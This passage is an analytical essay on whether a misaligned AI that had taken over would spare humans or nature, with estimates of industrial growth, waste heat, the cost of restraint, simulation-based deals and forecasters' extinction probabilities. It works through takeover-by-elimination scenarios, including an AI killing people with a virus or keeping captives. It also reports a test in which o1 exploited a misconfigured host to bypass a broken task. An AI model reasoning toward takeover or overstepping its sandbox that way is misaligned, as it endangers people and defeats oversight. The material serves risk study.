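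Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough research note from the institute Forethought, also expect the first doublings of an autonomous robot population to take about a year. They think growth would then accelerate as robots became easier to make, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it doubled after every three, and energy use kept pace, the industry would reach 870 times its original size in a little over five years, instead of the ten it would take at one doubling a year. They think doublings might eventually take only days or weeks, because fruit flies show that small machines with brains can multiply that fast.

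One reader of *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar-powered factories could not double so quickly, because copying a factory takes so much energy. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used to make it, so an economy running on today's panels would have trouble doubling much faster than once a year. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* also finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology.

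Davidson and Hadshar doubt that a shortage of materials would stop this growth, and they think world energy use could rise by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If all that energy came from nuclear or fossil fuels and were used on the Earth's surface, the simple formula gives 11 to 80 degrees of warming. Most life on Earth would die long before the industry reached its limit.

These estimates show how fast an automated economy could grow once it was working well. According to a note posted with Moorhouse's 2026 interview of Binder, his work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. Growth would also be slower during the build-up. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. That model starts with an intact economy full of human workers, so an AI that had just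 killed them would have a much harder start.

### Fuel, sunlight and land

The AI's energy source affects what it destroys first. Burning fossil fuels would do a great deal of damage before waste heat did. Naudé notes that burning all of them would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon and could warm the world by 4 to 10 degrees. People now burn about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year. If an AI doubled that every year, it would burn 5 trillion tonnes in about eight and a half years. It could avoid these emissions by switching to nuclear power, but that would still produce waste heat.

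Solar power warms the climate less. The ground under a solar panel would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway, so panels add heat only because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, even with perfectly black panels, the extra heat is only about 30% of the energy the panels absorb. To warm the Earth by 10 degrees this way, the AI would have to cover about a third of the Earth's surface with panels, which is more than all its land.

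It would therefore run out of land for solar panels before it overheated the planet, but by then the panels would have replaced the forests. If the panels turned a fifth of the sunlight that reached them into electricity, covering all the land would supply about 270 times as much energy as civilisation uses today, or about eight doublings. Floating panels could add more, but they would harm life in the sea.

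A smaller industry would leave most land untouched. In a discussion of *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, one commenter guessed that an early superintelligence would need at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably far less. With the same panels, 1% of the surface would supply about nine times today's energy use. That could be plenty for a new AI, but an industry that started at today's size and doubled every year would outgrow it in a little over three years.

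### Moving industry into space

Heat released in space doesn't warm the Earth. Abbot and Malani point out that a civilisation would escape the waste-heat limit if it moved its power and industry off the planet. Companies are already planning data centres in orbit, where sunlight is nearly constant. According to Nachtrieb and Smith, SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of them.

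In the hopeful scenario of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, robots are moving most industry into space by 2036, and 99% of the world consists of nature reserves and places kept much as they were in 2025. The scenario is a recommendation, not a prediction, and in it people are still in charge and want to protect the Earth. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* doubts that the change would be so easy even then. Only about 18% of the world is now under nature conservation, and moving industry into space would take a lot of work.

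A misaligned AI might make the same move because space has more room and sunlight. But it would have to build the rockets and the first space factories on Earth, and it would have only about ten doublings to move most of its growth elsewhere. It would also have to use the energy in space, because beaming solar power from orbit to data centres on the ground would heat the Earth just as a nuclear power station would.

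The AI could instead shade the planet. Blocking about 15% of the sunlight the Earth absorbs would cancel out 35 watts per square metre of waste heat. After one more doubling of industry, the AI would have to block about 29%, and after another, about 59%. A sunshade would therefore allow less than three more doublings, because the AI would be blocking all the sunlight before the third was complete. Plants would die from lack of light before then.

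Industry in space could also destroy life on Earth later, if the AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors that blocked the Earth's sunlight. If energy use doubled every year from today's level, it would reach the Sun's entire output in about 44 years. The AI would have to choose to let sunlight through to the Earth, though this would take less than half a billionth of the Sun's light.

### Running out of elements

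Industry on Earth might stop growing well before the planet overheated, because machines need some elements that are much rarer than the iron, oxygen, silicon and magnesium that make up most of the Earth. Living things have used the Earth's carbon for billions of years, yet they contain only a tiny part of it. An AI might similarly use only a small fraction of the planet.

Binder doubts that minerals would be a barrier, because mining is only about 1% of economic output. In his model, even if mining copper and similar metals took 20 times as much equipment, the maximum growth rate would fall only from about 79% to 75% a year. But his estimate of the rising cost of these metals covers only the first several doublings, and ten doublings would make the industry about a thousand times larger. Miners now produce roughly 23 million tonnes of copper a year, and perhaps 5.6 billion tonnes remain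 in deposits that people have found or expect to find. If production doubled every year, those deposits would last about seven and a half years.

A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worked out that extracting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the entire economy. The AI could replace some scarce metals with common ones. For example, aluminium is very common in rock and could replace copper in many power cables, although the cables would have to be thicker. But the AI might not find a substitute for every scarce metal.

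If shortages stopped the industry from growing once it reached 100 times its present size, it would give off about 4 watts of waste heat per square metre. That would warm the world by a little over 1 degree according to the simple formula, or about 3 degrees with the effects the formula leaves out. Much of nature could survive that warming, but the mines might do more harm than the heat, because an AI working poorer deposits would have to dig up more land for each tonne of metal.

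### An AI that stops growing

The calculations all assume an AI that keeps expanding, and not every AI would. An AI whose only goal was to avoid being switched off might stop at ten times the energy civilisation uses now. Its waste heat would warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree. If it also ran on nuclear or solar power, most forests could survive.

Christiano agrees that AIs may want things other than as many resources as possible, but those other goals could also be bad for nature. An AI might specifically want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, even if asteroids would do just as well. Or it might be too impatient to move its factories somewhere less harmful.

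Competition would make growth harder to stop. In Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?*, Binder argues that slow growth is unstable, because anyone who holds back falls behind those who don't. That is a good reason to expect fast growth from rival AIs or countries, but not from a single AI that rules the world.

Even at a growth rate of 0.1% a year, energy use would reach 870 times today's level in about 6,800 years, which is a short time for a forest ecosystem that has existed for millions of years. To protect nature permanently, the AI would have to cap its energy use on Earth or move its growth elsewhere.

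### How long human-only extinction might last

Human-only extinction may therefore be a stage that ends when the AI's industry destroys the rest of life. In the simplest case, it would last for

the time before expansion begins + number of doublings × time per doubling.

An AI that had just eliminated humanity might control very little working industry, because most power grids would soon fail. Suppose it began with a thousandth of the energy civilisation uses today. It would need about ten doublings to get back to the present level, and about 20 in total before waste heat warmed the Earth by 10 degrees. The table assumes that it uses nuclear power and starts expanding at once.

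| The AI's industry | Years until 10 degrees of warming |
|---|---|
| Starts at today's energy use and doubles every year | 10 |
| Starts at a thousandth and doubles every year | 20 |
| Starts at a thousandth and doubles every two years | 39 |
| Starts at a thousandth and grows 15% a year | 98 |
| Starts at a thousandth and grows 1% a year | 1,370 |
| Stops growing at ten times today's energy use | Never |

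A takeover by elimination would probably begin near the lower starting point, because an AI with a huge army of robots would have little need to kill everyone. Nature would then be spared for longer than if the AI already ran an automated world economy when the last humans died.

Much of nature might do better at first. If such an AI killed everyone in 2040 with a disease that infected only humans, forests could be spreading over abandoned farmland in 2045. If its industry then doubled every year, those forests could be dying of heat by the early 2060s. A prediction that nature would survive human extinction is therefore incomplete without a date.

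## Weighing its reasons to spare humans or nature

An AI that wanted to keep the Earth habitable would have to limit its industry for a while, or move it into space before the planet overheated. Doing so would mean giving up only a tiny fraction of the resources it might eventually own. Much of the argument is therefore about whether an AI would care even slightly about humans or nature, and whether caring that little would change what it did.

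### What restraint would cost

In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would delay an AI's expansion by probably less than a month, and very likely less than a year. He estimates that it would require well under a billionth of the resources AIs would eventually reach. Preserving the Earth would require more, though still probably less than a billionth. Keeping people only as uploads (scanned minds that run on computers) might require closer to a trillionth. In his reply to Soares under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guesses that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth more resources.

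These fractions are so small because sparing humans or nature would mainly delay the AI, and the universe is very large. As space expands, a few more galaxies each year move out of reach of anything leaving Earth. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that a year's delay would lose three galaxies, about one part in five billion of the reachable universe. A month's delay would lose one part in 60 billion. The loss would be greater if alien civilisations were also claiming territory. Matolcsi thinks the nearest expanding aliens are probably at least 100 million light years away, so a year's delay would lose at most one part in 100 million.

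Greenblatt's figure for preserving the Earth is the least secure, because it depends on how long doing so would delay the AI. Ord calculates that the AI would lose a billionth of its future resources by waiting five years. If there were aliens 100 million light years away, it could lose that much in about five weeks, and moving most of an industry into space might well take longer.

Preserving people as uploads takes the fewest resources because the computers that run them can sit almost anywhere while the AI turns the rest of the planet into factories. People in a shelter also need food, air and cooling, but the AI has to keep only the shelter habitable. A living Earth needs sunlight, a mild climate and most of the land and sea, so industry on the ground has to stop growing after a few doublings. An AI that only wanted people to survive would have no reason to accept that limit.

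Christiano compares these amounts with what people already spend. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and societies spend far more on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods that many of their members doubt exist. A billionth would be about $100,000 a year, enough to pay one or two park rangers.

### A slight fondness left over from training

Today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers then reward them for being helpful and considerate. That training could leave them with some concern for people even if much else went wrong. Christiano thinks preferences form messily, and that there are many plausible ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that created it. He knows of no convincing account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident it wouldn't.

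Humans are some evidence for his view. Many people care about whales, though evolution did not select for that. Anyone who is nearly certain that an AI would care less than a trillionth as much about weaker creatures has to explain why it would care so much less than humans, the only comparable minds anyone has seen. But humans are only one example, and they became kind by living in families and tribes, which no AI has done.

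Soares replies that making an AI care even a tiny bit is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. He means caring that would last after the AI had become as capable as possible and had thought its values through. A small amount may be easy to produce, but the AI also has to care about the right thing. He argues in *Niceness is unnatural* that human kindness is full of details that a very different mind would fill in differently. Power corrupts people, for example, and a slightly different kind of power might corrupt an AI in a way its developers had not guarded against.

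Yudkowsky and Soares give examples in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another part of their book's online supplement. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including a wish for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years. Or it might decide that all animals count nearly equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Its preferences would also affect one another. People who love nature might still want to remove the parasites that eat other animals alive, and an AI that liked humans might likewise want to alter humans.

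One reader of Greenblatt's notes expects a cruder failure, in which the AI runs simple simulations of humans who tell it all day that it is doing amazing work. An AI whose developers had rewarded it for pleasing people could want this, and it would not need real people to get it.

These examples are better evidence that the future wouldn't be good than that humans wouldn't survive. In several of them, people stay alive, though in conditions nobody would choose. Someone trying to help an animal also usually notices if it hates the help, and an AI could ask people what they wanted. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like humans, but he expects it to build an improved imitation, which he doesn't count as sparing anyone. So part of his disagreement with Christiano is about how far an AI could alter people before it had, in effect, killed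 them.

### Why caring a little might buy nothing

Even an AI that cared about the right people might not give them anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that having some human values is different from having all of them at a low weight, so an AI whose values are one-millionth human would not necessarily spend a millionth of its resources on humans.

A slight preference for human survival can be enough for an AI to spare people, depending on the form the preference takes. Suppose an AI gets 1 point for each unit of resources it spends on its main project and 0.001 points for each unit it spends on making people happy. It will spend nothing on people, however many resources it has, because every unit earns more on the main project. Now suppose it also gets a single bonus of 0.001 points if the people alive today survive, on a scale where the main project is worth 1 point in total. If keeping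 them alive takes a billionth of its resources, it gains a million times what it gives up, so it spares them.

Greenblatt's reader invents an AI of this kind. It loses 1 point for each human it kills, gains 1,000 for each star it uses for itself, and gains 10 for each star it gives to humans. If it killed everyone, it would lose 8 billion points, as much as it would lose by giving up 8 million stars, so it would accept a short delay to avoid killing them. But it would never give people a star, because it gains a hundred times as many points by using the star itself.

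An AI's values would protect the people and forests that exist now only if it valued those particular people and forests. An AI that only wanted happy creatures to exist could replace everyone with new creatures that needed less energy, and one that only wanted trees to exist could grow them wherever they interfered least with its other plans.

An AI that cares about humans or nature must also care enough to give up the resources needed to spare them. A commenter on an essay by Yudkowsky imagines an AI willing to pay one dollar for somebody's survival. If the AI's industry is dismantling the Earth, that person would need an artificial habitat in space, which would cost far more than a dollar.

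### The size of the Sun

People who expect AI to leave the Earth alone often point out that, even if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, the planet would need less than half a billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky replies that nobody should expect the French businessman Bernard Arnault to give them $77 just because he is rich, even though $77 is the same fraction of the roughly $170 billion he had.

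Readers objected that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. Yudkowsky explains in a follow-up that his point is narrower. Arnault could spend $77 on anything he wanted, but his wealth alone doesn't make him want any particular thing. If he spent $77 at a time on things chosen at random, he would run out of money after about two billion purchases, and the world contains far more things to buy than that.

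This is a good answer to anyone who relies on size alone. It is weaker against the claim that an AI would care slightly about humans, because they would have a closer connection to it than a random thing it might care about. They would have built it and written most of what it learned from. They would also already exist, so the AI would have to decide how to treat them, even if it chose to ignore them.

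Letting the sunlight through would also take deliberate work. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, from the same online supplement, explains that collectors between the Earth and the Sun would orbit faster than the Earth, so a gap would not stay in line with the planet unless the AI arranged for it to. The collectors would also give off heat, which would cook the Earth unless the AI aimed it elsewhere.

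Another hope is that an AI would leave people their sunlight in exchange for work. Under the economic law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, the more productive country saves one hour of work in 26 by trading hot dog buns for hot dogs. But the law assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't imply that the stronger one gains more from trading with its neighbour than from taking its land. Horses could still do useful work after cars arrived, but many were no longer worth the cost of feeding. Soares thinks an AI would stop trading with people as soon as it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

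### Goals about how things are done

The arguments so far treat an AI as caring only about results. *Owen Cotton-Barratt's Quick takes* (2024) argues that most possible goals are partly about process, meaning how the AI gets its results. For example, a person who wants to win at chess usually also wants to win without drugging the opponent. Developers will try to give AI systems goals of this kind, and if they fail, Cotton-Barratt expects the AI to have the wrong preferences about process rather than none.

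A small fondness for people would not stop an AI from killing everyone if it stood to gain a lot of power by doing so. A firm rule about how it may act, such as a rule against killing, might stop it however large the gain. A rule against damaging protected land could likewise save some forests from an AI that had no feeling for them.

Cotton-Barratt considers the objection that the AIs that seek power hardest will end up with the most. He agrees that competition would eliminate rules against gaining power, but not other rules. Once a single AI ruled the world, competition would no longer shape its goals. People and other AIs might also punish open power-seeking, in which case it would not be the best way to gain power.

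One reason to expect less from such rules is that an AI that has taken over has presumably already broken any rules it had about obeying its developers, so the rules it still follows may be strange. It might refuse to poison anyone but let its factories overheat the planet because it doesn't count that as killing.

An AI might also get round a rule that covers only its own actions by building a successor without that rule. Yudkowsky similarly argues that even a lazy AI might build a hard-working one, because doing so could take it the least effort.

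Yudkowsky also describes a security test of o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. The model had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but the program failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a badly configured control system on the test's host computer, and used it to launch a new copy of the program that printed the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training AI on hard problems makes it tenacious. The model also reached its goal in a way the testers had not intended. But the shortcut harmed nobody, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a model would break a rule against killing.

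### Buyers elsewhere

An AI that cared nothing for humans might still spare them if someone else would give it something in return. In the simplest case, an AI spreading through space might eventually meet an alien civilisation willing to trade for humans, so it could be worth keeping some. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of people's brains to sell. That would take very few resources, but everyone would be dead in the meantime. The equivalent for nature would be storing frozen seeds and DNA.

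Other versions involve trading partners the AI never meets. In acausal trade, two parties that can't communicate each predict what the other would do, and each does its part because it expects the other to do the same. A related idea is that an AI might treat its own kindness as evidence that similar minds elsewhere will be kind, including towards things it values.

Matolcsi turns this into a concrete proposal. Suppose that in another world, or another part of this one, a civilisation like ours builds AI safely and becomes enormously rich. It runs many simulations, realistic enough to fool a young AI, of societies about to build powerful AI. If the simulated AI takes over but leaves people free on Earth and changes its code so that it will never harm them, the civilisation gives it ten real planets; otherwise, the AI gets at most a computer to run on.

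An AI that takes over in the real world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let *q* be the probability that it is. Sparing the Earth gains it ten planets if it is in a simulation and costs it one if it isn't, so it should spare the Earth if

10*q* > 1 − *q*,

which means that *q* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9%. The AI would have to change its code early, before it was clever enough to tell the difference, and by the time it knew that its world was real, it would no longer want to harm anyone. If a year's delay cost it one part in 100 million of the universe, the payment would have to be far larger than ten planets. Matolcsi thinks enough people would be willing to offer one part in ten million, which is ten times that cost.

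Soares doubts that the buyers would have enough resources. If humanity is very likely to fail, worlds in which it succeeded may be extremely rare. In his example, success depends on 75 coin tosses all coming up right, which makes such worlds rarer by a factor of about 40 billion trillion. Their inhabitants would struggle to buy back a single star even if they offered everything they had. Matolcsi answers that the buyers could come from any civilisation similar enough to have had the same idea, not only from worlds that were like ours until today.

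Readers also objected that survivors a million years from now might not feel bound by promises that people made in 2024. They added that an AI that won could run simulations of its own, so a young AI would have less reason to believe the simulators were on humanity's side. Matolcsi himself lists several weaknesses, including that an AI might not take the idea seriously.

He also accepts that the deal would do little to prevent deaths during a takeover. An AI racing its rivals would lose part of its ten planets by using weapons of mass destruction, but it might gain a better chance at the whole universe. Such trade therefore gives a secure AI a reason to leave people alone, but offers much less protection against an AI that has to kill everyone to become secure.

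### How a small motive can come to nothing

Greenblatt describes three ways an AI could care slightly about humans and still let them die, one of which is impatience. An AI would lose only a tiny share of what it hoped to gain by waiting a month, but only if it valued the distant future almost as much as the present. If it valued everything 5% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the expected gain by about 0.4%, roughly four million times as much as a billionth. An impatient AI would also have less reason to take over, because much of the reward would come late, and it would be more willing to accept a deal.

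An AI racing a rival could lose even more by sparing humans or nature. Suppose two AIs have equally large industries that double every year, and one pauses for a month to keep the Earth habitable. Its rival's industry is then about 6% larger, and the pausing AI's share of the total falls from 50% to about 48.6%. If the industries doubled every month, its share would fall to a third. Both could pause together and lose almost nothing, so the loss depends on whether they could trust each other to do it.

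An AI could also neglect a small motive to spare humans or nature. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work. For example, managers at a company that takes in $100 billion a year would not meet to decide how to spend $100, a billionth of its income. Greenblatt thinks an AI might fail in the same way but considers it unlikely, partly because an AI running a huge industrial expansion might be better at looking after such details.

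A small motive could also count against sparing humans or nature. If sparing humans takes almost no resources, a slight dislike of them would be enough reason not to, as Christiano points out. The same is true of nature. Some people believe that most wild animals live miserable lives, and an AI that came to agree might want a world with far fewer animals.

### Sparing nature but not people

An AI that took over by killing everyone might still preserve the forests if it had picked up the goal of conserving nature. That goal may be easier to instil than a concern for human flourishing, because forests have no wishes for an AI to misinterpret and mostly need to be left alone.

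The usual objection is that such an AI would value humans too, and this is convincing for a dominant AI. If it valued people and nature equally, it would even spare people first, since keeping people alive in a shelter would take fewer resources than preserving the planet's ecosystems.

**A threatened AI, by contrast, gives up more by sparing people than by sparing nature.** In the earlier worked example, an AI that could probably survive alone would spare people only if it valued humanity's survival at more than about 0.37, on a scale where secure power is worth 1. At that stage, it would lose almost nothing by leaving the forests alone. If it valued humanity at 0.1 and nature at 0.001, it would kill all the people and spare the forests, even though it cared a hundred times more about the people.

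| What the AI keeps | Price for an AI that must eliminate humans | Price for a dominant AI |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, living freely | Very high | Probably under a billionth |
| A few captives | The risk of discovery or escape | Tiny |
| Forests and oceans | Almost nothing at first | Probably under a billionth |

The middle row is a problem for this scenario. An AI that valued humanity at 0.1 would have a good reason to lock a thousand people in a bunker before it released a virus, as long as this lowered its chance of secure power by less than about 0.07. (The limit is 0.07 rather than 0.1 because humanity would survive anyway in the 30% of attempts that failed.) It might instead keep frozen embryos and raise a new generation once it was safe. Human-only extinction would therefore need an AI that cared very little about humanity's survival or had no safe way to keep anyone. An AI working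 in secret with few robots might well be in that position, since taking a thousand prisoners is hard to hide.

An AI could also value nature in a way that set it against people. If it wanted as many species as possible to survive, it might notice that humans are the main reason so many are disappearing. It would then have a motive to remove people even if they didn't threaten its power. But a dominant AI could protect wildlife by keeping people in cities, so it would remove them for this reason only if it were also almost indifferent to human lives.

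Soares's argument about kindness also applies to conservation. An AI might think it had conserved a species by storing its DNA, or it might prefer a tidier forest without parasites or predators. A paradise for nematodes would still need soil, but it might not need birds or whales.

Sparing nature would also require the AI to give up more as its industry grew. A wish to conserve nature that was strong enough to protect it in the first year might be too weak after that industry had doubled several times, especially if the AI was impatient.

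### What tests of current models can show

Researchers can test a model's values by asking it to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving ten people or saving a wetland, and then working out what score for each outcome would best explain its choices. If a model consistently chose to save one person over a thousand hectares of forest, that would show how it ranked the two when asked, but not how much power it would give up to save either. A threatened AI would be choosing between human lives and its own power.

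A test in which the model gives up nothing by saving the forests would be more relevant to a dominant AI. Researchers could describe two futures that differ only in whether the forests survive and ask the model which it prefers. Indifference, or a preference for the future without forests, would be a bad sign. But choosing the forests would be weak evidence of real concern, because a model that had only learned what people like to hear would choose them too.

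Yudkowsky and Soares warn against treating an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time as 95% nice. It may behave well for reasons that have nothing to do with wanting people to flourish, and may behave differently once it has far more options. Researchers would learn more by giving a model a long task that takes longer if it protects a habitat, without mentioning ethics, and measuring how much delay it accepts. Even then, the model would be working for people who could correct it or switch it off. An AI that managed to take over would also be unusual, quite possibly because its developers' tests had failed to reveal what it wanted.

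## Estimating the probability of each outcome

Nobody can yet measure how likely a powerful AI would be to spare people or forests, so every published probability is a judgement. The estimates range from almost no chance of extinction to near-certainty. They differ partly because forecasters answer different questions, and much of the remaining difference comes from a few inputs. Greenblatt's estimate shows those inputs most clearly because he published each step.

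### Greenblatt's estimate, line by line

All of Greenblatt's figures in his notes for Redwood Research assume that misaligned AIs have already taken over. He begins with industrial expansion. He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared slightly or because someone else would reward them for it. He puts the chance that this motive would fail to save people at about 20%, for example because the AIs were impatient or racing each other. The chance that a motive exists and is enough is then

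0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68,

which he rounds to 70%. There is also perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more than this, which lowers the failure rate from 20% to about 15% and raises the result to 72%. A few AIs might not want to expand quickly at all. That leaves about a 25% chance that industry kills a large share of humanity. He puts the chance that it kills everyone at 15%. He doesn't show how he gets from 25% to 15%, but 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare anyone.

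He then adds two smaller risks. The AIs might actively want to kill people, or they might kill people to win or keep power, which includes takeover by elimination.

| Cause | Chance that it kills everyone | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large share die, including the 15% |
| Active motives to kill | 4% | 8% chance that many die, including the 4% |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |

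The figures for the takeover itself apply only if industry does not cause extinction. The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, or roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average. Expected deaths are therefore

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%,

which he gives as around 50%. This is an average over very different outcomes, and he doesn't claim that a typical takeover would kill half of humanity.

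### The input that matters most

Adding the three chances slightly overstates the total, because in some takeovers more than one cause would have been enough to kill everyone. If the causes are independent, the chance of extinction is

1 − (1 − *i*)(1 − *m*)(1 − *t*),

where *i* is the chance of extinction from industry, *m* from active motives and *t* from the takeover itself. Greenblatt's inputs give 22%. The table changes one of them at a time.

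| Change | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| No active motives to kill (*m* = 0) | 19% |
| Takeover itself twice as dangerous (*t* = 10%) | 27% |
| Takeover itself kills everyone half the time (*t* = 50%) | 59% |
| Industry kills everyone a quarter of the time (*i* = 25%) | 32% |
| Industry kills everyone half the time (*i* = 50%) | 54% |
| Industry almost always kills everyone (*i* = 87.5%) | 89% |

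The last row is based on a reader of the notes who found the argument reasonable but put the chance that an AI would care even slightly about humans at no more than 10–15%. The reader gave 1% to kindness learned in training, 1% to trade with humans in other worlds and 5–10% to dealings with aliens. The row uses the midpoint, 12.5%, as the chance of a motive, which leaves 87.5% for no motive. Changing only this figure, from Greenblatt's 85% to 12.5%, raises the chance of extinction from about one in four to nearly nine in ten.

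The 85% has parts of its own. In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would care enough for their own reasons at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason at about 75%, provided that they took trade with distant parties seriously and nobody offered more for a different outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be

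1 − 0.65 × 0.25 ≈ 84%.

Greenblatt accepts, however, that kindness in AIs and generosity in trading partners are correlated. If humans, on reflection, would not bother to rescue other humans, that would be evidence against both. Someone who rejects the trade argument altogether is left with 35%, which raises the chance of extinction in the formula to about 68%. His relatively hopeful estimate therefore depends heavily on trade with parties no one has encountered.

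After publishing the notes, he also raised his estimate of the chance that industry would kill more than half of humanity to perhaps 35%, and of the chance that it would cause something effectively like extinction to perhaps 25%. Much of the change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction.

The 5% chance of extinction from the takeover itself deserves more attention than its size alone would justify, because a small motive to spare people does little to reduce it. Another reader thought that by far the most plausible route to extinction was an AI killing everyone to make its takeover easier. Greenblatt replied that an AI might instead build up power slowly, and that killing 90% of people might not improve its chances much more than killing 30% would. Accepting the reader's view would mean raising *t* and leaving *i* unchanged.

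### Why other forecasters disagree

A forecast written in response to Greenblatt's gives a 29% chance that everyone dies or that only a tiny number survive in something like a zoo. It gives an 8% chance that a superintelligence kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. The 63% includes futures in which AI never takes over. The two forecasts differ sharply, even though 29% is close to Greenblatt's 25%, because only Greenblatt's figure assumes a takeover.

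The same forecast puts expected deaths given a takeover at around 89%. That figure follows if none of the 63% involves a takeover, all of the rest does, and the middle group loses half its people on average:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) ÷ (29 + 8) = 33 ÷ 37 ≈ 89%.

On this reading, a takeover would lead to extinction or a human zoo about 78% of the time. But the calculation excludes takeovers that kill almost nobody. If these made up 10 of the 63 percentage points, expected deaths would fall to 33 ÷ 47, or about 70%. The forecast differs from Greenblatt's mainly because it assumes people would resist until they won or died.

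Christiano's estimate is close to Greenblatt's. In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, he says a takeover has "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions of people. Billions of deaths need not mean extinction, so his 50% is compatible with Greenblatt's 25%. His main premise is that nobody understands AI psychology well enough to be confident that an AI wouldn't care about people at all. He could imagine someone arguing that the chance it cares is as low as 50%, but not 10%.

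One commenter in that discussion first gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people and, if it did, a two-thirds chance that it would kill everyone, making extinction about 33% likely. The commenter later lowered the 50% to perhaps 20%, though no new experiment or event had settled the question. Such a large change suggests that people hold these estimates loosely.

Yudkowsky and Soares are at the other extreme. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yudkowsky's p(doom) as over 95%. That is an overall probability, so if he means death from a takeover, his probability of death given a takeover must be at least as high. He and Soares differ from Greenblatt in believing that an AI grown as capable as possible would almost certainly keep no concern for actual humans, which puts *i* close to 1 in the formula.

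Soares also doubts that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive lead. Christiano considers such wars the most likely cause of death, yet Soares expects more deaths than Christiano does, because he thinks an AI's indifference alone would kill everyone. He is less certain about what might happen afterwards, and does not confidently rule out copies of people living on an asteroid turned into a computer, or in an alien zoo. He would still say that the original people had died, whereas Greenblatt counts an upload as a death only if the person would object to it.

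| Forecast | Assumes a takeover? | What it counts | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | Yes | Everyone dies | About 25% |
| The reply to Greenblatt | No | Everyone dies, or a tiny number survive in a zoo | 29% |
| Christiano | Yes | Billions die | About 50% |
| Yudkowsky | No | "Doom" | Over 95% |

### Nature's chances if everyone dies

Far fewer people have estimated the chance that nature would survive a takeover. In an online discussion of this question, one participant put it below 0.1% if AI had wiped out humanity. Another put it at about 1% in that case, partly to allow for being wrong about the whole problem, and at tens of percent if AI killed most people but not everyone.

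Allowing for error can account for the whole difference between 0.1% and 1%. Suppose someone is 95% sure of an argument that gives nature a 0.1% chance, and would give it 20% if the argument turned out to be wrong. That person's overall estimate should be

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 20% ≈ 1.1%.

Another way to reach a figure near 1% is to follow the route through takeover by elimination. Greenblatt's inputs give a 25% chance of extinction, including 5% from the takeover itself. Suppose that the killing leaves most other life intact 70% of the time, and that the AI then preserves nature 10% of the time. If nature never survives the other kinds of extinction, its chance of surviving is

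0.05 × 0.7 × 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 1.4%.

The 70% and the 10% are both invented. If the killing always spared nature, the 70% would become 100%, and the answer would rise only from 1.4% to 2%. A different value for the 10% could change the answer far more.

| How often the AI then preserves nature | Nature's chance, given human extinction |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.14% |
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 7% |
| Always | 14% |

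Someone who thinks nature has almost no chance of surviving and someone who gives it a few percent chance may agree about viruses and nuclear war. They disagree mostly about whether an AI that had just killed everyone would later limit its industry to protect other life.

The 14% ceiling in the last row depends on Greenblatt's view that a fifth of extinctions come from the takeover itself. If half did, the ceiling would be 35%, and the original 10% chance of preservation would give nature 3.5% instead of 1.4%.

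The calculation also leaves out two other routes. One is an AI that actively wants to kill humans but might have no motive to destroy forests. Applying the same 70% and 10% to Greenblatt's 4% estimate for active motives adds about 1.1 percentage points, for a total of 2.5%.

Nature could also survive if an AI kills everyone and then breaks down, a case Greenblatt's figures exclude. Suppose that five in every 100 extinctions caused by AI end this way, and that the killing again spares nature 70% of the time. No AI is left to build over the forests, so those five cases add 3.5 percentage points to nature's chance of survival. If its chance in the other 95 cases is 1.4%, its overall chance becomes about 4.8%. A small chance that the AI destroys itself by mistake can therefore affect this estimate more than the AI's regard for nature.

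The answer also depends on the date, because an AI that started with little industry might take 20 years to overheat the planet. Ten years after the last human died, nature might still be alive in 90% of the cases where the killing had spared it, even if the AI never meant to preserve anything. The original calculation would then give 12.6%. This could be right for ten years after human extinction even if 1.4% is right for the permanent outcome.

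### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament remains useful because its participants gave separate forecasts for catastrophe (more than a tenth of humanity dead within a five-year period) and extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left).

| Median forecast for 2100 | AI catastrophe | AI extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (88 people) | 2.13% | 0.38% |
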